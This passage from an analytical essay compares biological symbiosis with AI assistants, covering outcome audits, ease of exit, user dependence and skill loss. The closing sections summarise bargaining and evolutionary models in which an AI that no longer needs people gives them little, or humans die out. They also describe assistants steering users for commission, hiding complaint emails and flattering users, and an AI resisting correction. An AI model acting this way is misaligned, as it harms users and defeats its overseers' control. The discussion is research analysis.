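A user's later judgement is quicker to collect and covers things that bank statements don't. In Sharma and colleagues' study, ratings fell when people regretted what they had done, so asking a week after an important message or purchase would give regret time to appear. This would help less with false beliefs, because most of the users who had acted on a distorted belief still held it and would probably have praised the assistant a week later too. Factual questions such as "Did the money arrive?" are safer than questions about satisfaction such as "Was the assistant helpful?" because they are harder to answer wrongly. The questions should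 also come from outside the assistant, since an assistant that remembers the user's moods could learn to ask when she is cheerful.

The closest equivalent to TLR5's target is an independent record that the assistant can't alter, such as a bank statement, a shop's confirmation of a refund or an outside auditor's test results. An assistant with access to the user's email might delete a complaint from a shop, so the auditor should get the record directly from the shop or the bank.

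Even a record that nobody can alter covers only part of what matters. If an operator judges an assistant by how little its user spends, the assistant could improve its score by talking her out of a dental appointment. Adding a measure of health would make that harder, and so would asking the user which results she cares about before the assistant starts work. Disagreement between measures, such as ratings rising while refunds fall, also gives the operator a reason to investigate before it releases the version. OpenAI had such a warning in April 2025, when its testers' impressions didn't match its figures.

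Better monitoring also has drawbacks for the person it protects. Between 5% and 10% of people carry a mutation that disables TLR5, and they seem to be more prone to infection but less prone to autoimmune disease, in which the immune system attacks the body. For a user, the main drawback is lost privacy. An auditor who checks her bank statements to see whether her refunds arrived can also see where she shops and which clinic she visits. A small program on her own computer could instead count the refunds and send the auditor only the total.

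Relationships are much harder to measure than money. If an assistant encourages a user in a quarrel with her sister, no record will show what would have happened if the user had apologised. The sister's opinion would be the closest thing to an independent measurement, but she never agreed to take part. An assessor may have only the user's judgement months later, after the assistant has had time to influence it.

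## Keeping the user able to choose and to leave

A reliable measurement protects a user only if she can turn down a bad assistant or replace the one she has. Biologists call this partner choice. Many hosts are good at it, but a host can lose the ability because having a poor partner no longer hurts it much or because it can no longer live without its current partner.

### Several imperfect checks

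In *Hosts winnow symbionts with multiple layers of absolute and conditional discrimination mechanisms*, Montoya, Wendlandt and colleagues (2023) tested eight strains of root bacteria, ranging from useless to very helpful, on a small wild legume. Some plants received one strain and others one of the 28 possible pairs. The bacteria glowed red or green, so the researchers could see which strain had formed each nodule.

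In the pairs, the more helpful strain formed more of the nodules and left more living bacteria, both in nodules it occupied alone and in nodules it shared. The plants therefore seemed to favour more helpful bacteria at entry, between nodules and within nodules. A strain's success at entry also depended on which strain it was competing with, just as a mediocre assistant's success depends on which other assistants are for sale.

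To see whether this helped the plants, the team compared growth with each pair of strains to the average growth with each strain alone. If a plant grows to 2 grams with the better strain and 1 gram with the worse one, a plant that can't choose should reach about 1.5 grams with both. Plants grew more than this average with most pairs, and those that kept out more of the worse strain did better still. Two useless strains that formed almost no nodules next to better ones may account for much of this result. The team also couldn't tell whether the plants picked the better strains or those strains outcompeted the others to get in.

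Entry checks miss faults that show only later. The peas in *Policing the legume-Rhizobium symbiosis* let in the non-fixing strain because bacteria start fixing nitrogen only after the nodule has formed. Bacteria can also evolve past entry checks, because they reproduce much faster than plants and a plant would need a new mutation to recognise each new kind of cheat. A penalty for supplying no nitrogen works against any cheat. Bacteria can even pick up the genes for the right entry signals from other bacteria, according to *Inhibition of rhizobial cheaters by the host Medicago truncatula*.

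A user has the same reason to combine checks. Suppose 20 of every 100 assistants steer their users. A test before purchase rejects 14 of these and mistakenly rejects 8 of the 80 honest ones. Of the 78 that pass, 6 (about 8%) steer their users. If checks during the first months then catch half of those 6 and wrongly reject 5% of the honest ones, the share falls to about 4%. This works only if the two checks make different mistakes, because an assistant that behaves well whenever it recognises a test will pass a second test of the same kind.

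### Conditions that poor partners won't accept

A host can also set conditions that only a good partner finds worth meeting, which economists call screening. *Let the Right One In* (Archetti, Úbeda and colleagues, 2011) uses the bobtail squid as its main example. The squid's light organ contains enzymes that turn oxygen into compounds that are toxic to bacteria. Glowing takes about 20% of the bacteria's energy, but it protects them by using up oxygen. Mutants that can't glow normally are three to four times worse at colonising the squid, so the squid doesn't have to recognise them.

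In a numerical example from the same paper, half of the possible partners are good and half are poor. They receive these payoffs:

| | Good partner | Poor partner |
|---|---|---|
| Living alone | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Joining an undemanding host | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Joining a demanding host | 0.9 | 0.2 |

Good and poor partners both join an undemanding host, but only good partners gain by joining a demanding one. The host's benefit is 1.0 with a good partner, 0.4 with a poor one and 0.8 with none. If good and poor partners are equally common, an undemanding host averages 0.7, which is less than it would get alone. Making demands reduces the host's benefit by 0.05. Even if this reduction applies when nobody joins, a demanding host averages 0.85.

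A user's right to leave an assistant easily could be such a condition. Suppose two operators each earn $20 a month per user. One keeps its users by helping them, and the other by making it hard to leave.

| | Operator that helps | Operator that relies on lock-in |
|---|---|---|
| Users who leave each month if leaving is hard | 2% | 2% |
| Expected income per user | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Users who leave each month if leaving is easy | 3% | 15% |
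| Expected income per user | $667 | $133 |

If each operator spends $300 to win and serve a user, only a helpful operator can afford to let users leave easily. A large employer or a user union could demand easy exit before signing a contract. One person can't negotiate, but she can see which operators offer it. A free trial is weaker evidence that an operator is helpful, because one that expects to trap its users can also afford to give away the first month.

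Screening checks a partner when it enters but doesn't control what it does later. Archetti and colleagues note that a bacterium that doesn't glow could benefit from the low oxygen its neighbours create, if it got in. Similarly, an operator could accept strict conditions and then release a worse version of the assistant, so the user still needs to be able to replace it.

### How soybeans became less selective

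In 2007, Toby Kiers's group tested whether breeding had weakened soybeans' defences against poor bacteria. According to *Impact of plant domestication on rhizosphere microbiome assembly and functions*, a review, the team took six varieties spanning 60 years of breeding and grew them with a mixture of good and useless strains. The newer varieties produced less seed than the older ones, and their yield fell further below what they could produce with good bacteria.

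A likely reason is that breeders selected plants in fertile soil. A plant that gets its nitrogen from fertiliser loses little by housing useless bacteria, so breeders had no reason to favour plants that resisted them. *The Impacts of Domestication and Breeding on Nitrogen Fixation Symbiosis in Legumes* discusses another possibility, that some genes that help a plant choose bacteria also worsen a trait breeders wanted to improve. Six varieties are too few to show which explanation is right.

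Not all other crops have changed in this way. Millar, Piovia-Scott and Porter, in *Impacts of domestication on the rhizobial mutualism of five legumes*, compared crops with their wild relatives. At low levels of fertiliser, wild soybeans gained more from their bacteria than cultivated soybeans did, and cultivated chickpeas gave up the partnership at a lower level of nitrogen than wild chickpeas did. Lentils, peas and peanuts did not differ from their wild relatives in either respect. But each crop received only one strain of bacteria, so the experiment measured how much the plants benefited from the partnership, not their ability to choose between strains.

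Fertiliser can also weaken a plant's discrimination between strains within its lifetime. Oono, Muller and colleagues (2020), in *How do less‐expensive nitrogen alternatives affect legume sanctions on rhizobia?*, grew bean plants with a mediocre strain on one half of the roots and a more efficient one on the other. Adding nitrate removed the difference in nodule size between the two strains. It also reduced the mediocre strain's energy reserves, so that strain may not have gained overall. Nitrate did not weaken the penalty in the soybean experiment described earlier, but that experiment used only one strain.

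An employee whose company pays for her assistant and covers its bad purchases is like a plant in fertile soil. She has little reason to compare assistants, and she will look content to an operator that studies her behaviour. Refunds for unwanted purchases also give users less reason to compare, but they are still worth having. The comparison with soybeans is too pessimistic in one way, because a person who has stopped comparing assistants can start again as soon as the choice matters to her.

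### Hosts that can't live without their symbionts

Losing a partner is much more serious for an aphid. Bennett and Moran (2015), in *Heritable symbiosis*, call inherited symbiosis an evolutionary rabbit hole. Aphids now need the bacterium *Buchnera*. It entered one of their ancestors 150 million years ago, and almost all 5,000 aphid species still carry it.

Meanwhile, the symbiont deteriorates. Few bacteria pass from a mother to her young, so harmful mutations can spread by chance. The bacteria are also cut off from other strains whose genes could replace the damaged ones. *Extended genomes* notes that *Buchnera*'s proteins have become so sensitive to heat that they may limit where aphids can live.

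When a symbiont can no longer do its job, the partnership may break down, or the host may replace the symbiont or acquire a second one that fills the gap. Many sap-feeding insects have acquired a second symbiont and now need both. The bacterium *Sulcia* supplies them with eight of the ten essential amino acids, and other bacteria supply the remaining two, according to *The secret life of insect-associated microbes and how they shape insect–plant interactions*.

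Replacing a symbiont can also harm the host. In *Experimental Sodalis infection eliminates ancient insect symbiont*, Krüsemer, Carvalho and colleagues (2026) injected a new bacterium into grain beetles that already had a helpful one. The new bacterium spread to about 94% of their offspring, and by the third generation the old one had disappeared from every infected beetle the team examined. But more than half of the injected beetles were dead by day 50, while 80% of the others survived all 80 days. A user who changes assistants should therefore keep the old one until the new one has done the same work well.

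Vertical transmission, in which a host inherits its symbiont, gives the symbiont a stake in the host's success, which is one of the safeguards discussed earlier. In theory, it also lets the host come to depend on the symbiont. *The evolution of host-symbiont dependence* (Fisher, Henry and colleagues, 2017) compares 106 partnerships, using experiments in which researchers removed a helpful bacterium from its host. Hosts lost 52% of their fitness on average if they had inherited the bacterium, and 21% if they had picked it up from elsewhere. For inherited bacteria that provided nutrients, the loss was 61%. These are correlations, but they fit the theory. The age of the partnership made no detectable difference in the 54 cases where the team could estimate it.

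Nor does dependence show that the host has benefited. Lynch, Joshi and González-Casanova (2026), in *Coevolution of Codependent Hosts and Symbionts*, modelled partners that can't live apart. In the simplest case, the symbiont's behaviour doesn't affect how many offspring its host leaves, and mutations toward helping and toward selfishness are equally common. With strict inheritance, the long-run share of helpful gene variants in the symbiont is

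1 / (1 + e^(2Kβ))

where K is the number of symbionts in a host cell and β is the advantage a symbiont gains from one more selfish variant. If β is 0.01, the share is 45% with ten symbionts in the cell but only 12% with 100, because selection among the symbionts then outweighs chance. In the full model, selection among hosts pushes the other way, and strict inheritance can keep the symbiont helpful if the host population is large enough. But the result is often a stalemate in which the host is no better off than before the two began to evolve together. Biologists sometimes call such a relationship an addictive symbiosis. A user who can't manage without her assistant may likewise have gained nothing from it.

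### Two kinds of dependence

Partners in a symbiosis don't have to depend on each other equally. In *Variation and asymmetry in host-symbiont dependence in a microbial symbiosis*, Minter, Lowe and colleagues (2018) tested pairings of the ciliate *Paramecium bursaria* with algae. In some pairings both partners could live alone, in some each needed the other, and in some the host needed the alga more than the alga needed the host.

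Leverage is the ability to withhold something the other party needs, so it depends on who needs whom. A user can make demands if the assistant's operator needs her renewal, but if she needs the assistant, the operator can treat her worse without losing her. In the earlier steering example, half of the users who noticed the steering left, which cost the operator an average of $12 per user. If users depend on the assistant so much that only one in ten of those who notice leaves, the expected loss falls to $2.40, and steering becomes profitable at much smaller commissions.

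Close integration tends to increase the user's dependence more than the operator's. Every connected account and remembered preference makes the assistant more useful to her and harder to replace, while she remains one of the operator's millions of subscribers. A designer therefore can't treat a growing store of memories as a sign of a healthy relationship.

### What people stop being able to do

Relying on AI can weaken skills that people already have. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients during the three months before the centres introduced it, and in 22.4% during the three months after.

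The 19 doctors were experienced, which makes the drop more worrying. But the study compared two periods and was not a randomised trial, so changes in patients or workload could explain part of the drop.

Randomised trials have tested a related problem, whether people who use AI fail to learn in the first place. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 software developers learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant scored 50% on a test afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one, and were not significantly faster at the task. Participants who asked the AI for explanations tended to score better than those who had it write the code, but this evidence is weaker because participants chose how to use the AI.

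An assistant's design also affects how well its users do without it. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school students an ordinary chatbot, a tutoring version that gave hints, or no AI for mathematics practice. The ordinary chatbot improved practice scores by 48%, but once it was taken away, its users did 17% worse than students who had practiced without AI. The tutoring version improved practice scores by 127%, and its users largely avoided the later loss.

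None of these studies followed people who used a personal assistant for years. They suggest that a user who delegates all her negotiations or paperwork may become worse at them and at judging whether the assistant does them well. Unlike an aphid, she can practise again, but someone who has used an assistant since she was 16 may never have learned these skills.

### Attachment and the loss of GPT-4o

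People can also depend on an assistant emotionally. OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Many users protested, and within days the company restored the older model for paying subscribers. Huiqian Lai's *"Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human"* (2026) analysed 1,482 social media posts from the protest. Some users had built their work around the model, and others regarded it as a companion. Many objected mainly to having been given no choice.

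The protests resumed in late January 2026, when OpenAI gave users about two weeks' notice of the final withdrawal, but this time the company did not reverse its decision.

The 2025 protest shows how attachment can affect which variants survive. Users' affection kept GPT-4o available for another six months, although OpenAI had already withdrawn one version of it for flattering people. Some of these users may have benefited from the model. Their wish to keep it is evidence that they valued it, but weaker evidence that it was good for them, since people also rated flattery highly.

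Attachment can make an update feel like a loss even if the product stays available. De Freitas and colleagues reported in *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* that when the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023, many users felt their companion had become someone else and mourned the old one. Users therefore need protection against the sudden removal of features as well as the freedom to leave.

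### What a user can take with her in late 2026

Most major chatbots let people download their conversations, according to Tech and Social Cohesion (2026), in *How to Divorce Your Chatbot*. Google and Meta accept chat files from other services, and Claude accepts a summary of what another assistant remembers. Gemini can import both, according to Google's *ICYMI* (2026). Shanklin (2026), in *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information*, found the switch simple for anyone who knows where to look.

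These tools cover only part of what makes a personal assistant useful.

| What she has built up | Can she move it? |
|---|---|
| Conversations | Usually, as a file |
| What the assistant remembers | Often as a summary, which may leave things out |
| Instructions she wrote | Yes, by copying the text |
| Connected apps and permissions | She generally has to set them up again |
| The model's own habits | Only if she can run the same weights |

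The instructions are the easiest part to move, because she wrote them herself. ChatGPT allows 1,500 characters for them on its free plan and 5,000 on paid plans (Vonk, 2026, *Which AI assistant?*). Vonk also describes MCP, an open standard for connecting assistants to files and apps, which could make it easier to reconnect those apps to a new assistant.

Companies have a commercial reason to offer imports, since each one brings them a user and her history. MediaPost expected Gemini's import feature to matter a great deal to advertisers (*Google Lets Users 'Import Memories' Into Gemini*, 2026). Importing also leaves the original in place, so two companies hold the user's secrets until she deletes the old copy.

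The law gives users only a limited right to take their data elsewhere. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people obtain the data they have provided to a company in a machine-readable form and pass it to another company, if the first company processes it under a contract or with their consent. European regulators count records of what a person did as provided data, but not the conclusions a company drew from them. A user could therefore move her messages but might have no right to move the assistant's note that she gives in easily when she is tired. The EU's Data Act, in force for most purposes since September 2025, helps customers switch between cloud services, but lawmakers wrote those rules mainly for business computing. In California, the attorney general concluded in 2022 that people can ask to see a company's inferences about them, though this does not guarantee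 that they can use those inferences elsewhere.

### Design choices that keep exit possible

Exportable memory is the easiest safeguard to provide, and it works best in an open format that both the user and other assistants can read. She can then correct false memories as well as move the file. But a file that is easy to move is also easy to steal, and it may contain private details about her family. It can also carry self-copying text or a persona's demands into the next assistant, so she should read it before importing it. Even a complete file may not restore everything. *Effects of Wolbachia elimination and B-vitamin supplementation on bed bug development* (Hickin, Kakumanu and Schal, 2022) reports that when researchers removed the symbiont that supplies bed bugs with B vitamins and added the vitamins to their food instead, the insects' survival recovered, but their size and egg numbers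 recovered only partly.

If only the user holds the encryption key, the operator can't read or sell the AI's stored memory. Meta has promised this kind of encryption for a version of Muse. Encryption doesn't help the user leave unless she also has a copy of the memory, because the operator can delete a file it can't read. If she loses the key, she may lose the memory too. Encryption can also make it harder for an operator to detect misuse or for an auditor to investigate a complaint.

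A user is best protected against an unwanted update or withdrawal if she can keep running the model's weights herself. However, she needs suitable hardware and has to accept the security risk of an old model. Being able to keep the weights would also have let people go on using the version of GPT-4o that flattered them. An operator that won't publish its weights could instead promise to keep old versions available for a year, with warnings about known faults, so that users at least have time to switch.

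A user with a second assistant can compare the two and switch if one serves her badly. She might let one handle her shopping and have the other check a sample of the purchases. This costs more and exposes her data to another company, and two assistants built on the same model may make the same mistakes. The second assistant must also be able to do the first one's job. If it only does what the first can't, she will depend on both, like the insects that need both *Sulcia* and its partners.

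Regular periods without the assistant can preserve a user's skills and show whether she could manage if she had to leave. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration, concerned that automation was eroding pilots' skills, encouraged airlines to have them fly manually when conditions allow. A user would probably find out more by doing her own budget for a month than by going a single day without any help. However, the studies of skill loss did not test such breaks, and a break could harm someone who relies on her assistant because of an illness or disability. She could practise only the skills she wants to keep, or use the second assistant during the break.

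### Does easy exit weaken the assistant's stake in the user?

Letting users leave at any time can both strengthen and weaken an operator's incentive to steer them. In the earlier formula, steering is profitable when the extra commission exceeds p · V, where p is the added chance that the user leaves and V is the income the operator still expects from her. Easy exit lowers V, so the operator may care less about the user's future. But it also raises p, because a user who notices the steering can leave.

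Suppose users pay $20 a month. The table compares three cases.

| | Users who leave each month | V | p | Expected loss from steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving is hard | 5% | $400 | 1% | $4 |
| Leaving is easy, and users judge quality | 10% | $200 | 8% | $16 |
| Leaving is easy, and users chase discounts | 20% | $100 | 2% | $2 |

Easy exit protects users in the second case, even though it halves the expected length of the relationship. In the third case it makes steering more attractive, because people leave for reasons unrelated to how the assistant treats them. Easy exit protects users when it raises p by a larger factor than it lowers V. Designers and regulators should therefore make assistants easier to compare as well as to leave, and be wary of large bonuses for switching.

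Short relationships can also discourage operators from investing in users. An operator that spends $60 on computing to learn a new user's affairs needs three months of fees to recover the money. It could charge a set-up fee or ask for a three-month commitment, which would protect the investment without trapping her for years. She may also be more willing to share information with an assistant if she knows she can take that information back.

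A partner doesn't have to be hard to remove for a symbiosis to last. According to Archetti and colleagues, the bobtail squid releases about 95% of its glowing bacteria every dawn and the colony regrows during the day, yet the partnership persists. The squid doesn't do this to punish bad bacteria, so the case is only loosely similar to a user who leaves. But it shows that a symbiont can have a stake in a host that expels most of its kind every day, as long as those that remain do well there.

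## What happens when the AI no longer needs the user

Every way of tying an assistant to its user discussed so far relies on the operator wanting something from people, such as fees, data or renewals. If AI systems could get everything they need without people, those incentives would disappear. Mohseni models this case with bargaining theory, which studies how two parties divide what they gain by cooperating. The parties in his model are the entire human and AI populations, so only some of its results apply to one user and her assistant.

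### Why a bargain can leave people worse off

A party to a bargain will accept any deal that beats what it would get if talks failed, which economists call its disagreement point. Mutualism requires each party to do better than if the two had never interacted, which is the no-interaction baseline. A party's disagreement point can be much lower than this baseline if the other party can harm it or has made it dependent.

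This difference does carry over to a single user. Suppose her life before the assistant was worth 100 points on some scale. After two years she has lost the habit of doing her own accounts, and leaving would put her at 70. If the assistant keeps her at 75, she has good reason to renew every month. But the relationship is parasitic, even though both sides agree to it, because she is 25 points worse off than if she had never signed up.

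In Mohseni's model, humans and AI divide one unit of resources, such as land and energy. Humans get a share x, and their welfare is

u(x) = 1 − e^(−s·x)

where s is how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, humans had everything and s was 1, so their baseline is 1 − e⁻¹, or about 0.63. If AI makes resources five times as productive for them, they reach the same welfare with a fifth of the resources, because 5 × 0.2 = 1. Mohseni calls this share x_h.

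The AI produces κ(1 − x), where κ is its capability and x is the share that humans get, as long as x is at least x̄, the share that keeps human labour, institutions and infrastructure going. If humans get less than x̄, the AI's output falls to θκ(1 − x), where θ is the AI's independence. At θ = 0 the AI can produce nothing without humans, and at θ = 1 it doesn't need them.

### When exchange is enough

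Suppose that the AI doesn't care about people. With all the resources and no human help, it would produce κθ. By cooperating it produces κ(1 − x), which is more only if x is below 1 − θ. Humans need more than x_h to beat their baseline. A deal that benefits both sides therefore exists only if

θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h)

With fivefold productivity, and x̄ no higher than 0.2, the limit is 0.8.

| Independence (θ) | Largest share the AI would give up | Share humans need | Can exchange benefit both? |
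|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 20% | Yes |
| 0.7 | 30% | 20% | Yes |
| 0.8 | 20% | 20% | No |
| 0.9 | 10% | 20% | No |

The AI's capability doesn't affect the condition, because it multiplies what the AI gets with humans and what it gets without them by the same factor. A vastly capable AI could still gain from treating people well if it needed them for half its output, which would not be true of a much weaker AI that needed nothing from them. Higher human productivity raises the limit, to 0.9 if resources become ten times as productive, but never to 1.

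Humans may not get a good deal even when one is possible. Suppose that θ is 0.5, x̄ is 0.05 and a breakdown in talks would cost humans half their pre-AI welfare. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power would offer them about 7.6% of the resources, just enough to leave them with the same half they would have after a breakdown, even though their cooperation would double the AI's output. Mohseni tested 16,384 combinations of values and found that a good deal was possible in 62.3% of them, but humans got one from an uncaring AI in only 36.8%. These figures reflect the ranges he chose and are not probabilities. Competition between AIs would help humans, but no AI would bid more than 1 − θ for their cooperation.

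Humans also have leverage if they can make a breakdown harmful to the AI. Once the AI is fully independent, humans can stay above their baseline only if they can destroy more than a fraction x_h of its potential output, a fifth in this example. The ability to destroy 30 units would be enough against an AI that can produce 100, but not against one that can produce 1,000. Even where the threat works, the relationship isn't a mutualism, because the AI would do better if there were no humans.

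### Suppliers who can be replaced

An AI's dependence on humans in general may not help any particular group of them. Suppose two towns can each maintain an AI's power stations. Each town had a welfare of 100 before AI and would have 60 without a deal. If one town asks for terms that would give it a welfare of 90, the other can offer to accept 80, and the bidding continues until the winner gets only the 60 it would have had without a deal. In Mohseni's model, this happens however badly the AI needs the work, unless the suppliers join together or control something that nobody else can provide.

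The operator can replace a user's training data with similar data from other people, but it can't replace her fee this way, because the next customer's $20 adds to hers. Losing her $20 a month would still hardly affect a company with a billion users, though it would matter if many users withheld their fees together through a user union.

Control over computing could divide people further. Mohseni works out an example in which 5% of the population controls the chips and data centres that an AI depends on. Even if the AI doesn't care about this elite at all, they stay above their baseline until the AI's independence passes about 0.92. Everyone else needs the AI to care a great deal about them even when its independence is 0.5. The gap comes from assuming that the others have less bargaining power and more to lose from a breakdown. Without those assumptions, they too would need no care at 0.5.

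### How much the AI would have to care

Mohseni measures alignment by α, the weight an AI gives to human welfare, with the remaining 1 − α going to the AI's own goal. These weights describe what the AI reliably does, not what it feels.

Suppose that independence is complete. Leaving humans the share x_h costs the AI κ·x_h of its own output and gives humans their baseline welfare, b_H. The AI will do this only if it cares enough about them, so the alignment needed is at least

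κ·x_h / (κ·x_h + b_H)

The table uses x_h = 0.2 and b_H = 0.63. The last column is Mohseni's exact result for an AI with all the bargaining power.

| Capability (κ) | Lowest possible requirement | Requirement if the AI has all the bargaining power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.997 | 0.998 |

The rise toward 1 occurs whatever units are used for the AI's output and human welfare, although the individual numbers depend on those units. The rise depends on what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals: as the AI becomes more capable, the value to it of one more unit of resources grows without limit relative to that unit's value to humans. If human productivity rose as fast as the AI's capability, the requirement in the last column would stay at about 0.73.

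An AI may also care about a measure of human welfare, such as ratings, instead of welfare itself. Suppose it gives the measure a weight of 0.9, but only a quarter of any change in welfare shows up in that measure. By Mohseni's formula, it then behaves like an AI that gives real welfare a weight of about 0.69. Training an assistant to care more about its user's ratings is therefore a poor substitute for training it to care about the user.

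### Helping people as insurance

Lo and Zhao's *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* proposes another reason for AI to help people. All copies of a model share the same weights, and often the same data centres, so one fault or attack can stop them all. If people then repair the systems that have helped them and leave the others broken, helping people insures an AI against such failures.

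Suppose that helping reduces a copy's growth by 10% in each training cycle and that a shared failure happens once in 50 cycles. The AI can't repair itself, and people restore only the copies that were helping. The table shows four families of models over 49 normal cycles and one failure. Sizes are percentages of the size a family that never helped would have reached before the failure.

| Copies that help | Size before the failure | Size after the failure |
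|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| 5% | 78% | 3.9% |
| 20% | 37% | 7.4% |
| All | 0.6% | 0.6% |

The family in which a fifth of the copies help grows largest, to about 13 times the size of the family in which all of them help. No AI has to plan this, because families with a better mixture outgrow the others.

The incentive weakens once AI can repair itself. If people identify the helpful copies perfectly, the share of helping that selection favours is

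p/c − (1 − p) · h_A/h_H

where p is the chance of a failure in each cycle, c is the cost of helping, and h_A/h_H is the AI's capacity for self-repair relative to the human capacity to repair it. With p at 0.02 and c at 0.10, as in the table, the share falls from 20% to about 10% when self-repair reaches a tenth of human capacity, and to zero at about a fifth. Helping can therefore stop paying long before AI can manage without human engineers.

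A growing number of AI copies has the same effect if people can repair only a limited number of systems. Suppose self-repair starts at 5% of the human capacity available to each copy. If the number of copies rises a little more than fourfold, each copy's share of human help shrinks until self-repair equals a fifth of it, and helping people is no longer advantageous, even though the technology hasn't changed. If AI families can also put resources into repairing themselves, Lo and Zhao find that selection switches abruptly from helping people to self-repair as soon as self-repair gives more protection for the same resources.

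In the model, humans don't die out if AI can't repair itself at all, though they may do badly for a long time. A shrinking human population restores fewer AI systems, so failures reduce the AI population and the harm it does. If AI can repair itself, chance can decide the outcome. In one set of 1,000 simulations with identical starting conditions, the AI became helpful enough to keep the human population growing in 52% of runs within ten human generations. In a run where humans died out, the AI had fewer early failures to slow its growth.

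Lo and Zhao present these thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts. They mostly assume that AI behaviour adjusts to new conditions at once, but in three examples where they tracked the adjustment, it typically took 12 to 45 human generations.

For a personal assistant, the closest case so far is GPT-4o, which users got restored in 2025 by protesting, whether or not it had helped them. After an ordinary outage, the operator's engineers decide what to repair, and they may know nothing about how well the assistant served any particular user.

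### A model in which the need never ends

Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, is more hopeful about lasting mutualism. In the model, humans and AI can strengthen each other, while governance (rules, monitoring and the power to reverse decisions) restrains conflict between them. Chakraborty ran simulations from 1,225 starting points that differed in how developed the AI was and how strong governance was. Humans and AI both did well in 52.5% of the simulations, AI dominated in 40.5%, and the other 7% ended in a state that brought little benefit. AI dominated most often when it started out highly developed.

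In the simulation, coexistence scored 0.991 on an index under moderate governance, compared with 0.320 under no governance and 0.352 under excessive governance. Excessive governance prevented domination but held back useful AI, and the system took 85 units of time to recover from a shock to its institutions, compared with at most 7.4 under moderate governance.

Chakraborty can't show that the partnership would survive if AI stopped needing people, because he assumes that it will keep needing them for data, energy, maintenance and legal permission. In Mohseni's terms, θ never reaches 1. Chakraborty also proves that under certain conditions the system settles into a single stable state, but not that people do well in it. He describes the simulations as illustrations, so their percentages don't estimate real-world odds. His results are more useful while AI still needs people, when too little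 or too much oversight could waste the opportunity.

### Very unequal partners in nature

Some very unequal partnerships have lasted, which might seem to count against Mohseni. In these cases, people are like the weaker partner, even when that partner is the symbiont rather than the host.

Mitochondria have lived inside other cells for more than a billion years. They have lost most of their genes to the host's nucleus, but they persist because nearly all complex cells still need the work they do. Despite this long partnership, the single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondrion after acquiring another way to do the work it still needed the mitochondrion for.

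Domesticated animals, by contrast, persist because people control their breeding and care. This has made some species extremely numerous, but a hen in a battery cage gains nothing from her species' numbers. Those numbers also last only as long as people want the animals. Mohseni notes that most of the horses and mules in the United States disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. People keep many of the remaining horses because they enjoy riding them or are fond of them.

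In these cases, the weaker partner survived because the stronger one either still needed it or chose to keep it, which supports Mohseni's account. We can't infer from them whether an AI would choose to keep people, or how well it would treat them.

### Comparative advantage

The economics writer Noah Smith argues in Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that people could keep well-paid work even if AI were better at everything. Suppose a given amount of computing power can produce $1,000 of value as a doctor or $2,000 as an engineer, while a human doctor produces $200 in the same time. If the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient, together they produce $2,200. Using the AI as the doctor would give up $2,000 of engineering to gain $800 of medicine.

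This works only if something limits the amount of AI without limiting people in the same way. Computing power is such a limit, but energy is not, because people need it too. If more energy could easily be turned into more computing power, the owners of AI might bid up the price of energy until people couldn't afford food or heating. Smith compares this to what happened to horses, which lost out to motor vehicles in the competition for city land and for the time people spent on upkeep. He therefore wants laws that stop data centres from taking too much energy and land.

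In Mohseni's terms, comparative advantage means only that θ is below 1. If human work raises an AI's output from 95 to 100, then θ is the ratio of the two, 0.95, and the AI will give up at most 5% of the resources in exchange for that work. This is too little if people need 20%, and they may get less than 5% if one worker can replace another.

While the economy still needs workers, the evidence is more encouraging. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) reports that the share of US national income paid to workers fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019. It estimates that further automation would lower this share but raise the average wage, although wages could fall in some sectors.

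*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2025) argues that even a selfish superintelligence would often hold back. If people could flee to a rival AI, it would take less so that they stayed. If they couldn't, it might tax them rather than seize everything, so that they kept producing. Suppose it could either seize 100 units this year and only 10 in each later year, or tax 40 units every year. Taxing is better for it if it values each year's income more than two-thirds as much as the previous year's. If it had only one chance to take anything, people could refuse to produce a surplus until it paid them in advance.

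People are better off being taxed by an AI than losing everything to it, but they can still end up worse off than they were before AI. All three arguments also require people to produce something the AI wants. If the AI could get 50 units a year from the same land without them, it would have no reason to accept 40 in tax. Thompson argues that designing AI to care only about the short term could backfire, because a patient AI has more reason to keep people productive. An operator that judges its assistant by this month's revenue creates a similar problem.

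### Goals that can be satisfied

An AI that wanted only a limited amount would have less reason to take what people need. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) shows that extra options can't lower the best result a system could achieve, provided that gaining them requires no sacrifice and leaves its existing options unchanged. They may not raise it either, so whether more resources help depends on the goal and the environment. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that an AI that strictly maximised one quantity would struggle to pursue anything as broad as "power", because it would have too many possible plans to compare. This argument is weaker, since an AI could use rules of thumb, as companies do when they pursue profit.

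Developers could also deliberately aim for limited goals. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) recommends satisficing (seeking enough of something rather than as much as possible), along with caps and taxes on resource use.

Mohseni accepts that limited goals would make near-perfect alignment unnecessary, since an AI that could get what it wanted without taking anything from people might leave them alone. But people may also want to be able to correct the AI, and even a limited goal gives it a reason to resist. Suppose that control counts for a quarter of people's welfare and that the AI's goal is fully met. If people would correct the AI 10% of the time, it needs an alignment of at least 0.29 to accept their control. If they would correct it half the time, it needs 0.67. More effective oversight therefore requires an AI that cares more about the people overseeing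 it.

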